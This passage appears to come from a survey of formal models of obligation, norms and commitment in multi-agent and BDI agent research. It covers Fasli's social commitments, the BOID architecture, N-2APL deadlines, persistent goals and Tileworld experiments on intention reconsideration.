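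*Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?* (Fasli, 2004) describes a later version of the system in more detail. O(i, j, φ) means that agent i is obliged to agent j to bring about φ, and a special symbol for the whole society lets the same operator express norms that apply to everyone. Two steps connect a role to an obligation.

The first link is from role to social commitment. If a role carries a commitment to φ, and agent i holds that role in some relationship, then another agent holds a partner role in the same relationship and i is socially committed to that agent to bring about φ. A secretary can therefore be committed to her boss in this way only if someone holds the post of boss, a condition that Panzarasa and colleagues did not impose.

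The second link defines what a social commitment contains. For two individual agents, i is socially committed to j to bring about φ exactly when all of the following hold:

- i is obliged to j to bring about φ;
- j has a right over i, such as the right to impose a sanction;
- i intends φ;
- i and j mutually believe all of this.

Fasli's example is John, a PhD student who plays for the university football team on Sundays. As a student, he is committed to following the advice of his supervisor, Sandy, and as a player, he has a commitment to the team to play. On Friday, Sandy asks him to finish a paper by Monday. She can hold back his progress if he doesn't, and the team can exclude him if he misses the match. John prefers to write the paper. He drops his commitment to play and tells the team, which decides to keep him as a player.

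In this model a broken commitment has a consequence, since the creditor still has the right to impose a sanction after the debtor drops the obligation. But John gets out of his obligation easily. Under one of Fasli's axioms, an agent doesn't believe that something is an option while it prefers something else. John also follows what she calls a reliable strategy, which means he keeps a commitment only as long as he believes that fulfilling it is an option. So his preference for the paper is enough to end his obligation to the team. On this point Shoham's account is closer to how promises work, because it doesn't allow agents to release themselves from what they owe to others.

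The ending of the story also conflicts with the first link in the chain. John is still a player, and the player's role carries a commitment to play, so the rule implies that he is still committed to playing. But Fasli says explicitly that an agent may drop one of a role's commitments without dropping the role. To allow this, the rule would have to include exceptions or apply only when the agent takes on the role.

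Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *A Modal Approach to Intentions, Commitments and Obligations*, derive obligation from the agent's own choices. A decision leads to an intention but doesn't change the state of the world. When the agent commits itself to the intended action, that action becomes obligatory, though the agent may never perform it. Their logic distinguishes what ought to be the case from what an agent ought to do. It also takes past events into account, so it can show a breach by comparing how the agent reached a situation with how it had committed itself to reach it.

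This order is nearly the reverse of Shoham's. He starts with obligation and defines a decision as a kind of obligation, whereas Dignum and colleagues start with a decision and reach obligation by a further act. Their account suits promises, where someone decides to do something and then gives their word. It suits a role's duties less well, because John's place in the team may oblige him to play on a particular Sunday before he has formed any intention about it. Fasli's chain can start from the role itself.

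### Being obliged, believing it and adopting it

Part of the difficulty in all these models is that "the agent has an obligation" can mean that the agent is in fact obliged to do something, that it believes it is, or that it has adopted the obligation by making what it owes one of its goals. Any of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose the shopping agent bids 90 euros for the camera and has three days to pay if it wins. The table lists four possible outcomes.

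| What happens | Obliged to pay? | Believes it is? | Has the goal of paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wins, but the notice never reaches it | yes | no | no |
| The seller waives the payment, but the message is delayed | no | yes | yes |
| The agent knows it has won and decides to keep the money | yes | yes | no |
| The agent knows the seller has waived the payment, but its owner wants to pay anyway | no | no | yes |

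In both the first and third rows, the seller sees that no money arrives, but the remedies are quite different. In the first case, sending the notice again would probably be enough, and a penalty would punish the agent for lacking information. In the third case, the agent already has that information, and a penalty might change its mind.

Shoham's theory can describe only the last row, in which the agent has decided to pay without owing the seller anything. Introspection rules out the first row, because an agent always knows its obligations. It also rules out the second, because an agent that isn't obliged believes that it isn't, and if its beliefs are consistent, it can't also believe that it is. Good faith rules out the third row, because it requires an obliged agent to believe that it will pay, and an agent that has decided to keep the money doesn't believe this.

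Under the principle of automatic adoption in the model of Panzarasa and colleagues, a secretary may be unaware of her duty, but if she knows it, she can't decline to do it. Fasli uses separate operators for obligation, belief and intention, so her logic can describe an obligation that an agent neither believes it has nor intends to fulfil. But her definition of social commitment joins the three again. Because an agent takes on a role's duties as social commitments, it must also intend to carry them out.

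These constraints are reasonable if one team writes all the agents and wants them to be dependable. In an open system, they assume that the cases a seller most needs to worry about never occur. An agent that can represent all four rows needs a step in its deliberation where it decides whether to turn an obligation it believes it has into a goal, and it may refuse.

Someone with access to the shopping agent's memory could fill in the last two columns of the table, but they would have to consult the auction's rules, the record of bids and whatever the seller has agreed to since to fill in the first. AGENT-0 appears to store the obligation itself only because its designer counts the stored entry as the obligation. If a fault erased the entry for Smith's boarding pass, the airline's program would no longer be committed to him in Shoham's sense, but Smith would still have his confirmed reservation.

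## How does an agent decide when obligations conflict with its goals or with each other?

An agent that can recognise an obligation without automatically adopting it needs a way to decide what to do about it. Some designs leave out this decision. Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) extended the agent language AgentSpeak(L) so that an agent that accepts a new norm creates plans to meet its obligations and suppresses plans that would violate a prohibition. The agent can adapt to rules its programmer never saw, but it can't decide to break one it has accepted.

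In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues argued that obeying a norm should be a choice. They rejected a filter that removes every goal that would break a norm, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could. They also opposed writing norms into an agent's code, because a norm can become obsolete and an agent may have to deal with others from systems with different norms.

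### Norms and obligations as events

Dignum and colleagues use "norm" in a narrow sense, which they illustrate with an office. If the staff start at nine because this makes meetings easier to plan, starting at nine is a norm. Nobody punishes a person who arrives at ten, although someone who always does may slowly lose standing. If the organisation instead makes starting at nine a rule and cuts the pay of people who are often late, it becomes an obligation.

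They therefore rank situations in two ways. The ranking for norms depends on how good a situation is for the group, and the ranking for obligations depends on the penalty the agent would face. Each pair of debtor and creditor has its own ranking for obligations, so an agent's obligations to one creditor must be consistent, but its obligations to two creditors can conflict. Shoham's theory excluded such conflicts.

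The agent stores its obligations in conditional form, for example "when c holds, I am obliged to Bob to bring about p". When the agent comes to believe c, the interpreter puts a "deontic event" on the event queue. The agent then looks for plans that respond to this event, so the obligation makes it deliberate but doesn't determine what it will do. The obvious plan is to bring about p, but an unscrupulous agent might have a plan for evading its creditor, for instance by leaving the country.

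### Al, Bob and Chris

The paper's main example is Al, an agent that gathers information for others in an organisation. Al owes one task to Bob, its boss, and another to Chris, a colleague. Both tasks are due at the same time, and Al can't do both. Obligations to a boss rank higher, so if nothing else matters, Al does Bob's task.

Dignum and colleagues then add a norm that anyone who doesn't intend to do a task they owe should tell the person concerned. This norm depends on Al's own intentions, so it can't apply until Al has decided not to do a task. In the ordinary loop, Al wouldn't consider the need to tell that person until the next cycle.

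An example with invented figures shows why this is too late. Suppose Bob's task would take Al 3 units of effort, the penalty for not doing it is 2, and leaving Bob uninformed adds a further penalty of 10. If Al can send a message without effort, the best choice is to skip the task and tell Bob, for a penalty of 2. If the message system is down, skipping the task brings a penalty of 12, so Al should do it. An agent that considers only the task compares 3 with 2 and skips it in both cases. If the message system is down, on the next cycle it has to accept the further penalty of 10 or try to reverse its decision.

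In the modified loop, the interpreter adds potential deontic events before the option generator runs, so that Al considers the norm in time. These are events that would arise if Al made certain choices, in this case the need to tell Bob and the need to tell Chris. The option generator then lists sets of plans that Al could adopt together, instead of single plans, and the deliberator selects one set.

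There are eight options:

| Task that Al does | Whom Al could tell |
|---|---|
| Bob's | Chris, or nobody |
| Chris's | Bob, or nobody |
| Neither | both, only Bob, only Chris, or nobody |

Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. But suppose there is also a norm against overburdening colleagues under severe stress, and Chris is under severe stress. If neither this norm nor the obligation to Bob takes priority, Al could instead do Chris's task and tell Bob, and still count as socially responsible. The choice then depends on Al's preferences, which Dignum and colleagues compare to personality. For example, they call an agent "legalistic" if it ranks all obligations above norms, and a "social conformist" if it does the opposite.

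The number of options an agent must consider when it looks ahead grows quickly with the number of tasks. If the tasks are mutually exclusive and the agent can send a message to each creditor, three tasks give 20 options and ten give 6,144. The agent could shorten the list by considering only the most important events, but it might then miss a conflict it needed to foresee.

### Ordering beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

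In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) generalize from Al's case by having the agent work out the consequences of its options before it commits to one. Many methods of resolving conflicts in artificial intelligence look for the smallest set of items that clash, which here would be the two tasks, but Al's best choice also depends on what would follow from each decision.

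BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of default rules of the form "if a, then w", and the agent applies a rule unless it has already concluded the opposite of w. The calculation has four steps.

1. Start with the set of facts that the agent has observed.
2. Find the rules whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion doesn't contradict it.
3. Apply the rule with the highest priority and add its conclusion to the set.
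4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything new.

The result is called an extension, and it represents what the agent intends to do, given what it believes.

Priorities depend mainly on the order of the four components. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because putting desires before beliefs would be wishful thinking. They name each order by its initials. An agent is "social" if obligations come before desires and "selfish" if they come after, much as with the order of a role's rules. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, also classify agents by how they resolve such conflicts.

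In one of their examples, an agent plans a trip to a conference. Slightly restated, its rules are:

- Belief 1: the flight is expensive, because the secretary has already booked it.
- Belief 2: if the flight is expensive and the trip is within budget, the hotel is cheap.
- Belief 3: if the flight is expensive and the hotel is good, the trip is over budget.
- Intention: attend the conference.
- Obligation: if attending, stay within budget.
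- Desire: stay in a good hotel.

The table compares a social agent with the order BIOD and a selfish one with the order BIDO.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply beliefs | expensive flight | expensive flight |
| Apply the intention | attend | attend |
| Apply the next component | obligation: within budget | desire: good hotel |
| Return to beliefs | cheap hotel | over budget |
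| Try the last component | desire blocked | obligation blocked |

The agents have the same rules, and only the order of the last two letters differs.

This result depends on belief 3, but the rules that Broersen and colleagues list include no equivalent. Without it, the selfish agent never concludes that the trip is over budget, so by their definition it can still apply the obligation. It would then plan to have an expensive flight and a good hotel and to stay within budget, whereas the outcome they report for this agent omits the budget. The missing rule is easy to add, but its absence shows that a BOID agent recognises a conflict only if its beliefs include the facts that make two things incompatible.

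A social agent may also break its obligations. With the order BIOD, an existing intention overrides a new obligation. For example, an agent that intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother still goes to the cinema, unless it reconsiders.

If the priorities leave ties, the calculation can produce several extensions, and the agent has to select one. Al's case calls for this version of the architecture. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as choosing at random or taking the extension that satisfies the most desires. They admit all of these have drawbacks and leave the matter to later research. They wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog to test different types of agent on small examples like the conference trip. Two decades later, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) returned to the architecture in *BOID* to make explicit how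 an agent adopts future goals, ranks them and forms intentions.

### Roles that rank goals

A BOID type applies the same order to all of an agent's obligations, whoever they are owed to. People's priorities vary more than this. Someone may cancel lunch because the boss needs a report but refuse to help the boss move house. Cavedon and Sonenberg (1998), in *On social commitment, roles and preferred goals*, had used roles to represent such differences. In their framework, a role limits the area in which one agent can influence another. It also specifies how an agent should balance obligations from different relationships against each other and against its own preferences.

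Al's role as Bob's subordinate would give Bob's task its priority. If the ranking is attached to the role, an organisation can specify it once for everyone who holds that role. But an organisation has no authority over its members' other relationships. Dignum and colleagues point out that if Al's obligation to Chris came from a family tie, it might be hard to compare with the obligation to Bob.

### Three obligations and one budget

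Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, describe an agent that takes on conflicting obligations while buying a book for its owner. It bids $35 for a copy on eBay and promises to buy through a broker, El Cheapo, if the broker can find one for less than $30. The owner then says he needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders a copy from Amazon for $40. At that moment it wins the auction, and the broker finds a copy for $28. The agent now owes money to three sellers, but the owner can spend no more than $50 and wants only one copy.

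Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, unless Amazon waives the fee. If the agent doesn't pay on eBay, its public reputation will suffer. Letting the broker down causes some hassle and harms the agent's reputation only with the broker.

| Seller paid | Total cost | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | damaged public reputation; trouble with the broker |
| eBay | $45, including the fee | trouble with the broker |
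| El Cheapo | $38, including the fee | damaged public reputation |

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg give an example in which each source of motivation favours a different seller. The agent should pay Amazon if it judges by the likely penalties. The norms give priority to public commitments, which favours eBay. The owner's desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo.

They use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no general method will combine such rankings satisfactorily. Arrow showed that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the combined ranking should respect any preference that no source opposes, and that no single source should always decide the result. A fixed order like BOID's violates the second condition, because the highest-ranked source always prevails.

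A simple alternative is to choose the option that ranks first under at least two of the three sources, but this doesn't help when a different option ranks first under each. The agent could also convert all its motives to a common scale, so that a strong desire could outweigh a small penalty. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg object that the weights would be fixed, even though $10 matters less to someone with a higher income. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but a common scale can instead use a formula that takes income into account. It is harder to justify the numbers, such as the dollar value of a good reputation on eBay.

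In the story, the agent never has to choose. Amazon waives its fee, the eBay seller turns out to have misdescribed the book, and the agent buys the copy for $28.

### Deadlines and limited time

Obligations often conflict only because there isn't enough time to fulfil them all. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, designed a language called N-2APL for such cases. In it, a conditional obligation has four parts:

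⟨condition, O(agent, result), deadline, sanction⟩

For example, if a conference is collecting reviews and has assigned a paper to a reviewer, she must return her review before the conference notifies the authors, or the organisers will blacklist her. When this obligation takes effect, the organisation's software sends an event to her agent. The agent stores the review as a goal with a deadline and gives it a priority based on how important it is to avoid the blacklist.

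The programmer has to rank the goals and sanctions and specify how long each plan takes. If the agent can't do everything, it goes through its plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps a plan if it can carry it out along with those already kept, in order of their deadlines, and finish each one on time. It also rejects any plan that would break a prohibition more important than the plan's goal.

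Suppose that at 9:00 an agent who works as a reviewer has three jobs and can do only one at a time. In order of priority, they are a family emergency that will take three hours and must be over by 13:00, a review for a major conference that takes three hours and is due at 16:00, and a workshop review that takes two hours and is due at 15:00. The agent keeps the emergency, which ends at 12:00, and the conference review, which ends at 15:00. If it added the workshop review, that review would go before the conference review because it is due earlier, and the conference review would then finish at 17:00, an hour late. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction.

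Alechina and colleagues prove that the time this procedure takes grows at most with the square of the number of plans. Finding the best possible schedule is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of plans increases. Their procedure is faster partly because one high-priority plan outweighs any number of lower-priority plans, and partly because it only has to find an acceptable schedule. For example, if one plan is incompatible with two others of equal priority, the agent may keep the one and drop the two. They also prove that adding prohibitions with deadlines in clock time would make the problem intractable again.

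An N-2APL agent abandons an obligation once it can no longer meet the deadline, because it will incur the sanction whatever it does. Most programme chairs would rather have a late review than none, but a chair who wanted a late review from this agent would need to issue a second obligation with a later deadline and a new sanction.

### Weighing a sanction against the cost of complying

N-2APL needs only a ranking of goals and sanctions. If the agent can express costs in numbers, it can use a simple rule that Dignum and colleagues describe as the utilitarian view: comply when

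probability of being caught × size of the penalty > cost of complying

Suppose a train ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros. If inspectors check 4 per cent of passengers, the expected fine is 2.40 euros, so the agent travels without a ticket. If they check 6 per cent, the expected fine is 3.60 euros, so the agent buys one. The two costs are equal at 5 per cent.

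Later designs let an agent make this kind of comparison while it runs. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues criticized earlier architectures for restricting an agent's autonomy more than the norms required. Their agents can choose which norms to violate, provided they know the utilities involved.

Frank Dignum, who had worked on the case of Al, returned to the problem in 2026 with Winikoff and two other researchers in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*. They wanted a method that works with existing agent languages. They turn each norm into a goal with three plans: one for violating the norm, one for complying with it, and one for when it doesn't apply. The programmer links this goal to the agent's ordinary plans at a point where the agent can still comply, for example before it boards the train. The programmer also attaches the expected consequences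 to each plan, and the agent chooses a plan based on its preferences among those consequences.

In one example, a commuter can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train. A train ticket costs 1 unit, and the expected fine, which accounts for both its size and the chance of being fined, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor representing its attitude toward spending money on a public good.

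- With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than 1.5, so the agent buys it.
- With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent knowingly travels without one.

The norm can also affect the choice of transport. If driving costs less than both the ticket and the anticipated fine, an agent with a car drives. If it had not known about the norm, it would have taken the train, believing the journey was free.

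Winikoff and colleagues implemented this scenario in Jason, a widely used language for BDI agents, without modifying the language. They claim that no earlier approach does this while also letting agents add steps to a plan, violate norms on purpose and change plans because of a norm. Their evidence is one small scenario with costs they chose themselves. They did not test larger systems or measure how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down, and they leave both to future work.

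### Has an agent that prices penalties taken on the duty?

Suppose two agents buy train tickets while inspectors check 6 per cent of passengers. When the railway withdraws its inspectors, one agent keeps buying tickets and the other stops. The second agent seems never to have accepted a duty to pay, and to have considered only the risk of a fine. Alechina and colleagues say their agents are like the second one. They assume that an agent wants to avoid sanctions, but not that it prefers to fulfil its obligations.

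Such an agent also ignores how its conduct harms other people. If the penalty for a late review is fixed, the agent treats a late review that delays one paper the same as one that holds up the whole conference.

A designer of an open system might reply that motives don't matter, because she needs sanctions that work on every program that enters, and she can set larger penalties for more harmful breaches. This is reasonable, but it demands a lot of the sanctions. If inspectors catch 4 per cent of offenders, the fine has to be 25 times the harm for the expected fine to equal it. Sanctions don't deter breaches that nobody can detect, and a blacklist isn't much of a threat to a program whose owner can register it again under a new name.

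Dignum and colleagues instead respond by giving the agent a further reason to comply. They suggest that a decent society has a norm that people should fulfil their obligations whenever they reasonably can. If an agent accepts that it has an obligation but rejects this general norm, the penalty is its only reason to comply. If it accepts the norm, it also has a reason that doesn't depend on being caught. In the train example, we could represent this by counting any breach as a loss of 4 euros on top of the expected fine. The agent would then buy the 3-euro ticket even if there were no inspectors.

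When set to 0.5, the factor that Winikoff and colleagues use halves the felt price of the ticket, but the agent still compares that price with the anticipated fine. It stops buying tickets once that fine falls below 0.5. The agent is more willing to pay than other agents, but it still has no reason to pay if there is no fine.

A critic could say that an extra loss of 4 euros is just another price, since the agent will break its obligation when a ticket costs 5 euros and nobody checks. Ranking every obligation above every desire would answer this objection, but the agent would then sacrifice its most important goal to avoid a trivial breach. People who take their duties seriously don't behave like that. A reviewer can have a duty to the conference and still miss a deadline because of a family emergency.

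What she does afterwards may be better evidence. If she was writing the review only to avoid the blacklist, she has no reason to do anything more once she is on it, but if she accepted the duty, she still has reason to warn the programme chair and send the review late, just as Al still has to tell Chris.

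## When should an agent hold to a goal, and when should it give it up?

Once an agent has settled on a goal, it has to decide how long to keep pursuing it. A reviewer's agent might accept a paper for review, and later its owner might have more urgent work for it, or the conference's website might be down. Whether the agent continues with the review depends on its internal commitment.

Someone committed to being at the airport by six will try more than once to hail a taxi, then walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift, but she would be too committed if she hijacked a bus. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, thinks it is hard for a rigorous theory to account for both this persistence and its limits. Commitment spares an agent repeated deliberation, but it also makes the agent continue even as things get worse, so the very idea of commitment involves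 some irrationality.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define how committed an agent is by specifying when it can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In slightly simplified notation, agent a has a persistent goal that p when:

P-GOAL(a, p) = GOAL(a, later p) ∧ BEL(a, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(a, p) ∨ BEL(a, never p), ¬GOAL(a, later p))

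In words:

- a has the goal that p will be true later;
- a believes that p is not true now;
- before a drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

Suppose an agent has the persistent goal p, "the conference has my review". It can't drop this goal just because the paper is dull or a better job has come along. It may drop the goal if it believes that p is already true or can never become true, even if that belief is false. If a fault makes the agent believe that it has already sent the review, it may stop even though the conference has received nothing.

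A second version adds a third condition under which the agent may drop the goal, which is that it comes to believe that q, its reason for the goal, is false. Cohen and Levesque use this version to tie a goal to background beliefs and to other goals. For example, an agent that looks for a hotel only because it intends to go to a conference can stop looking once it no longer intends to go.

The reason, q, could also be "I hold this role". This extends Cohen and Levesque's idea, since they did not introduce q for this purpose, but it fits well. The agent has the goal of delivering its review relative to being a reviewer for the conference, and may drop the goal if it comes to believe that it is no longer a reviewer. If the organisers remove the agent without telling it, it remains committed.

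Under the formula, the agent may drop the goal when q fails, but doesn't have to. An agent that has resigned as a reviewer may still finish the review, whereas in the four-operation model, leaving a role deletes the role's goals. The formula also gives the right result for a secretary who already intended to keep the correspondence in order before she took the job. Her own goal is not conditional on q, so it still binds her after she leaves.

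However, the formula represents which changes might release an agent from a goal, not why the agent has it. Adding another condition for dropping a goal only makes the definition easier to satisfy, so every persistent goal also counts as persistent relative to any q. The secretary's own goal is therefore also relative to her job, and to unrelated things such as the weather in Lima.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

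Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it through goals. They can then attach different rules for dropping intentions to otherwise similar agents. In their logic, the future branches. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch from now on, and "optional" if it holds on at least one. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and U means "until". If we write Iφ for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will come about whatever happens, the three strategies are:

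- Blind: Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U BEL(φ))
- Single-minded: Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- Open-minded: Iφ → inevitable(Iφ U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up if the result is no longer one of its goals.

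Suppose three agents each intend to deliver a review by Friday. The table shows what a programmer would expect them to do as the week goes on.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent forms the intention | works on the review | works on the review | works on the review |
| Tuesday: its owner's priorities change, and the review is no longer one of its goals | continues | continues | stops |
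| Thursday: the conference closes its review system early, and the agent finds out | continues | stops | has already stopped |

Rao and Georgeff match two of these strategies with Cohen and Levesque's. A single-minded agent with true beliefs corresponds to one with a plain persistent goal, and an open-minded agent with true beliefs corresponds to one whose goal has a reason attached. Neither match is exact. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that success is impossible before it gives up, while a single-minded agent may give up as soon as it is unsure whether success is possible. An open-minded agent can drop a goal for any reason, not only one stated in advance.

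The blind agent in the axioms also differs a little from the one in the table. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent that intends something also has it as a goal and believes it to be possible. A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, so until then it must also believe that success is possible. It therefore can't find out on Thursday that the system has closed. They also assume that no intention lasts forever, and from this they prove that a blind agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. If the system has closed for good, that belief will be false. An actual program would probably just keep trying to submit the review.

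Rao and Georgeff also prove that if the agent's beliefs are true, it will succeed. They admit that this theorem is less useful than it looks, because the proof never uses the assumption that the agent acts on its intentions. A more useful theorem is that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded, provided it does only what it intends to do and keeps believing that success is possible. Their logic also deals with a puzzle that the computer scientist Drew McDermott described in 1982. An agent that is sure it will deliver its review might conclude that the review is taken care of and stop working on it. In this logic, the agent knows that its success depends on carrying out its intentions, so its confidence gives it no reason to stop.

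### Objections and repairs

Singh argues that persistent goals are too hard to drop. In one example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. He should be free to change his mind, but he would have to keep a persistent goal because he hasn't reached Mars and doesn't believe that getting there is impossible. Attaching a reason to the goal doesn't help, because he wanted to go so that history books would mention him as a pioneer of space travel, and he still wants that.

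Cohen and Levesque could reply that Joe's goal also depended on the training being bearable. But then they would have to list in advance everything that might change his mind, which nobody can do. Setting q to "I still want to go" would cover every case, but the goal would no longer commit him to anything.

Singh considers a more general repair, which lets an agent drop an intention when pursuing it takes too much effort or when the result would come about anyway. He thinks this reduces to the rule that an agent should intend something for as long as doing so is useful. The rule is uncontroversial, but an agent following it would have to work out at every moment what is best for it, and would gain nothing from having intentions. This objection is strong against the repaired version but weaker against the original, because an agent with an ordinary persistent goal only has to check two beliefs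 and doesn't need to reconsider whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

Singh's own solution is to give each commitment a level. Commits(x, p, c) means that agent x is committed to achieving p to level c, and x intends p if c is greater than zero. The level is how much effort the agent is willing to spend, which it sets when it adopts the intention, based on how much it expects to gain. It doesn't reconsider until it has spent well over that amount or has run out of safe, low-effort things to try. If Joe set his level at two years of effort and the training takes six, he reconsiders at some point during it. This is close to how people behave, though it doesn't let Joe change his mind before he starts.

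Singh concludes that a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends. This seems to count against a mixed strategy that Rao and Georgeff find particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A reviewer with this strategy could give up on delivering a review and still insist on reading the whole paper.

Rao and Georgeff address a different problem in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where an agent has as a goal anything it believes to be inevitable, including that the sun will rise. They change how goals relate to beliefs so that this no longer follows. In their version, someone can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. This matters for a theory of commitment because a patient who was committed to the pain would have to keep trying to feel it if the anaesthetic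 worked.

Despite these objections, the theory has remained a standard starting point. The handbook chapter *BDI Logics* (2015) begins its review of the field with a version of Cohen and Levesque's approach that Herzig and colleagues had slightly reworked in dynamic logic, a logic that describes what holds after an action.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

None of these definitions specifies how often an agent should check whether its intentions still make sense. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this question experimentally in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles into the holes. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (Simari and Parsons, 2004) describes the simplified version, which has no tiles and in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. The agent always knows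 where the holes are and plans a route to only one at a time.

A "bold" agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a "cautious" agent reconsiders before every step. The standard measure of success is effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as four steps. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 steps. A cautious agent plans before each step and arrives after 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps. If the hole disappears after 30 steps, only the bold agent scores. If instead the hole disappears after two steps and another opens nearby, the bold agent still walks all the way to the empty square.

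Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment can improve an agent's performance, which also depends on how fast its world changes. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) compared bold and cautious agents on a 20 by 20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, on a scale from 1 to 80, and had planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most.

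Caution hurts an agent's performance in a slowly changing world even when planning uses no resources, which is puzzling. Schut and Wooldridge argue that an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change. This explains why boldness does no harm in such a world, but not why caution does, since a cautious agent loses nothing by checking its plan.

Pollack's replication, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, published through NASA, used a richer Tileworld. The agent has to watch its fuel, can stockpile tiles, and earns more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. More committed agents tended to do better. The gap between the most and the least committed was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In the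 slowest world, scores varied too much to show a clear difference. In the fastest, both the most and the least committed agents failed at nearly everything.

As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then declined, though it never became negative. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, an agent has more options to think about and less time to do so, which makes it more valuable to ignore some of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. Cautious agents never outperformed committed ones in her experiments. They did in Schut and Wooldridge's, but only when thinking took no time, which probably explains the difference.

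### Deciding when to reconsider

In all these agents, the designer fixes the level of commitment in advance. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, describe an ideal alternative, an agent that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions.

The problem arises for Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a factory and takes them to a laboratory. Milou sets out for room A and finds the main door closed. Another door is accessible, but only through a cluttered corridor. Milou's navigation system rates its current plan's adequacy from 0 to 1, and the rating falls to 0.2. This causes Milou to deliberate, and it decides to visit room B first. When it returns, the main door is still closed and the rating drops again. Milou deliberates again but has no alternative left, so it keeps its intention to visit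 room A and takes the corridor.

Milou's goal was difficult but never impossible, so with a persistent goal of visiting room A *first*, it would have gone straight down the corridor. The second deliberation changed nothing, and by the ideal standard Milou should have skipped it. But Milou could not have known this without checking for alternatives. A real agent can only estimate whether deliberation will be worthwhile.

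Schut and Wooldridge built an "adaptive" agent that makes such an estimate. They treat deliberation as one more action, with an expected benefit and a cost in time, and let the agent choose between deliberating and taking the next step of its plan. In Tileworld, the rule comes down to a simple comparison. The agent continues if

distance to its current hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

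If the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, the threshold is 5. The agent carries on if it is four steps from its hole and reconsiders if it is seven steps away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Its commitment fell as the world changed faster, as expected. It also fell as planning took longer, which is odd, because slow planning is normally a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. This fits their rule, which counts new holes but has no term for planning time. The adaptive agent also had an advantage because the researchers gave it the rate at which holes appear, which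 stayed constant. They planned to have later agents learn this rate.

These comparisons show which strategy beats the others, but not how close any of them comes to the best possible decisions. Simari and Parsons tried to measure this by calculating the best action for every possible state of the grid. A 3 by 3 grid has 4,608 states, but a 5 by 5 grid already has more than 838 million, so they had to use approximations, such as having the agent consider only the few nearest holes. The approximations did better than a BDI agent on a 7 by 7 grid, but worse on a 20 by 20 grid. The BDI agent's plans take little computation even in a large world, and this seems to be the real argument for intentions, since an agent that could calculate everything would do better without them.

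### Who benefits from persistence?

An agent that abandons a hole halfway in Tileworld loses a few points at most, and nobody is waiting for it to finish. Abandoning a review also affects the conference that is expecting it, because the programme chair has stopped looking for other reviewers.

Internal commitment gives the chair some protection. If she knows the reviewing agent is single-minded, she can expect it to keep working for as long as it believes it can deliver, even if its owner loses interest. An open-minded agent may stop on Tuesday, while another reviewer could still finish by Friday. But the chair can't observe what the agent believes or wants, and none of the three strategies requires it to tell her when it stops. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) then defined joint commitments, which require each member of a team to care about the state of the group's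 effort as a whole.

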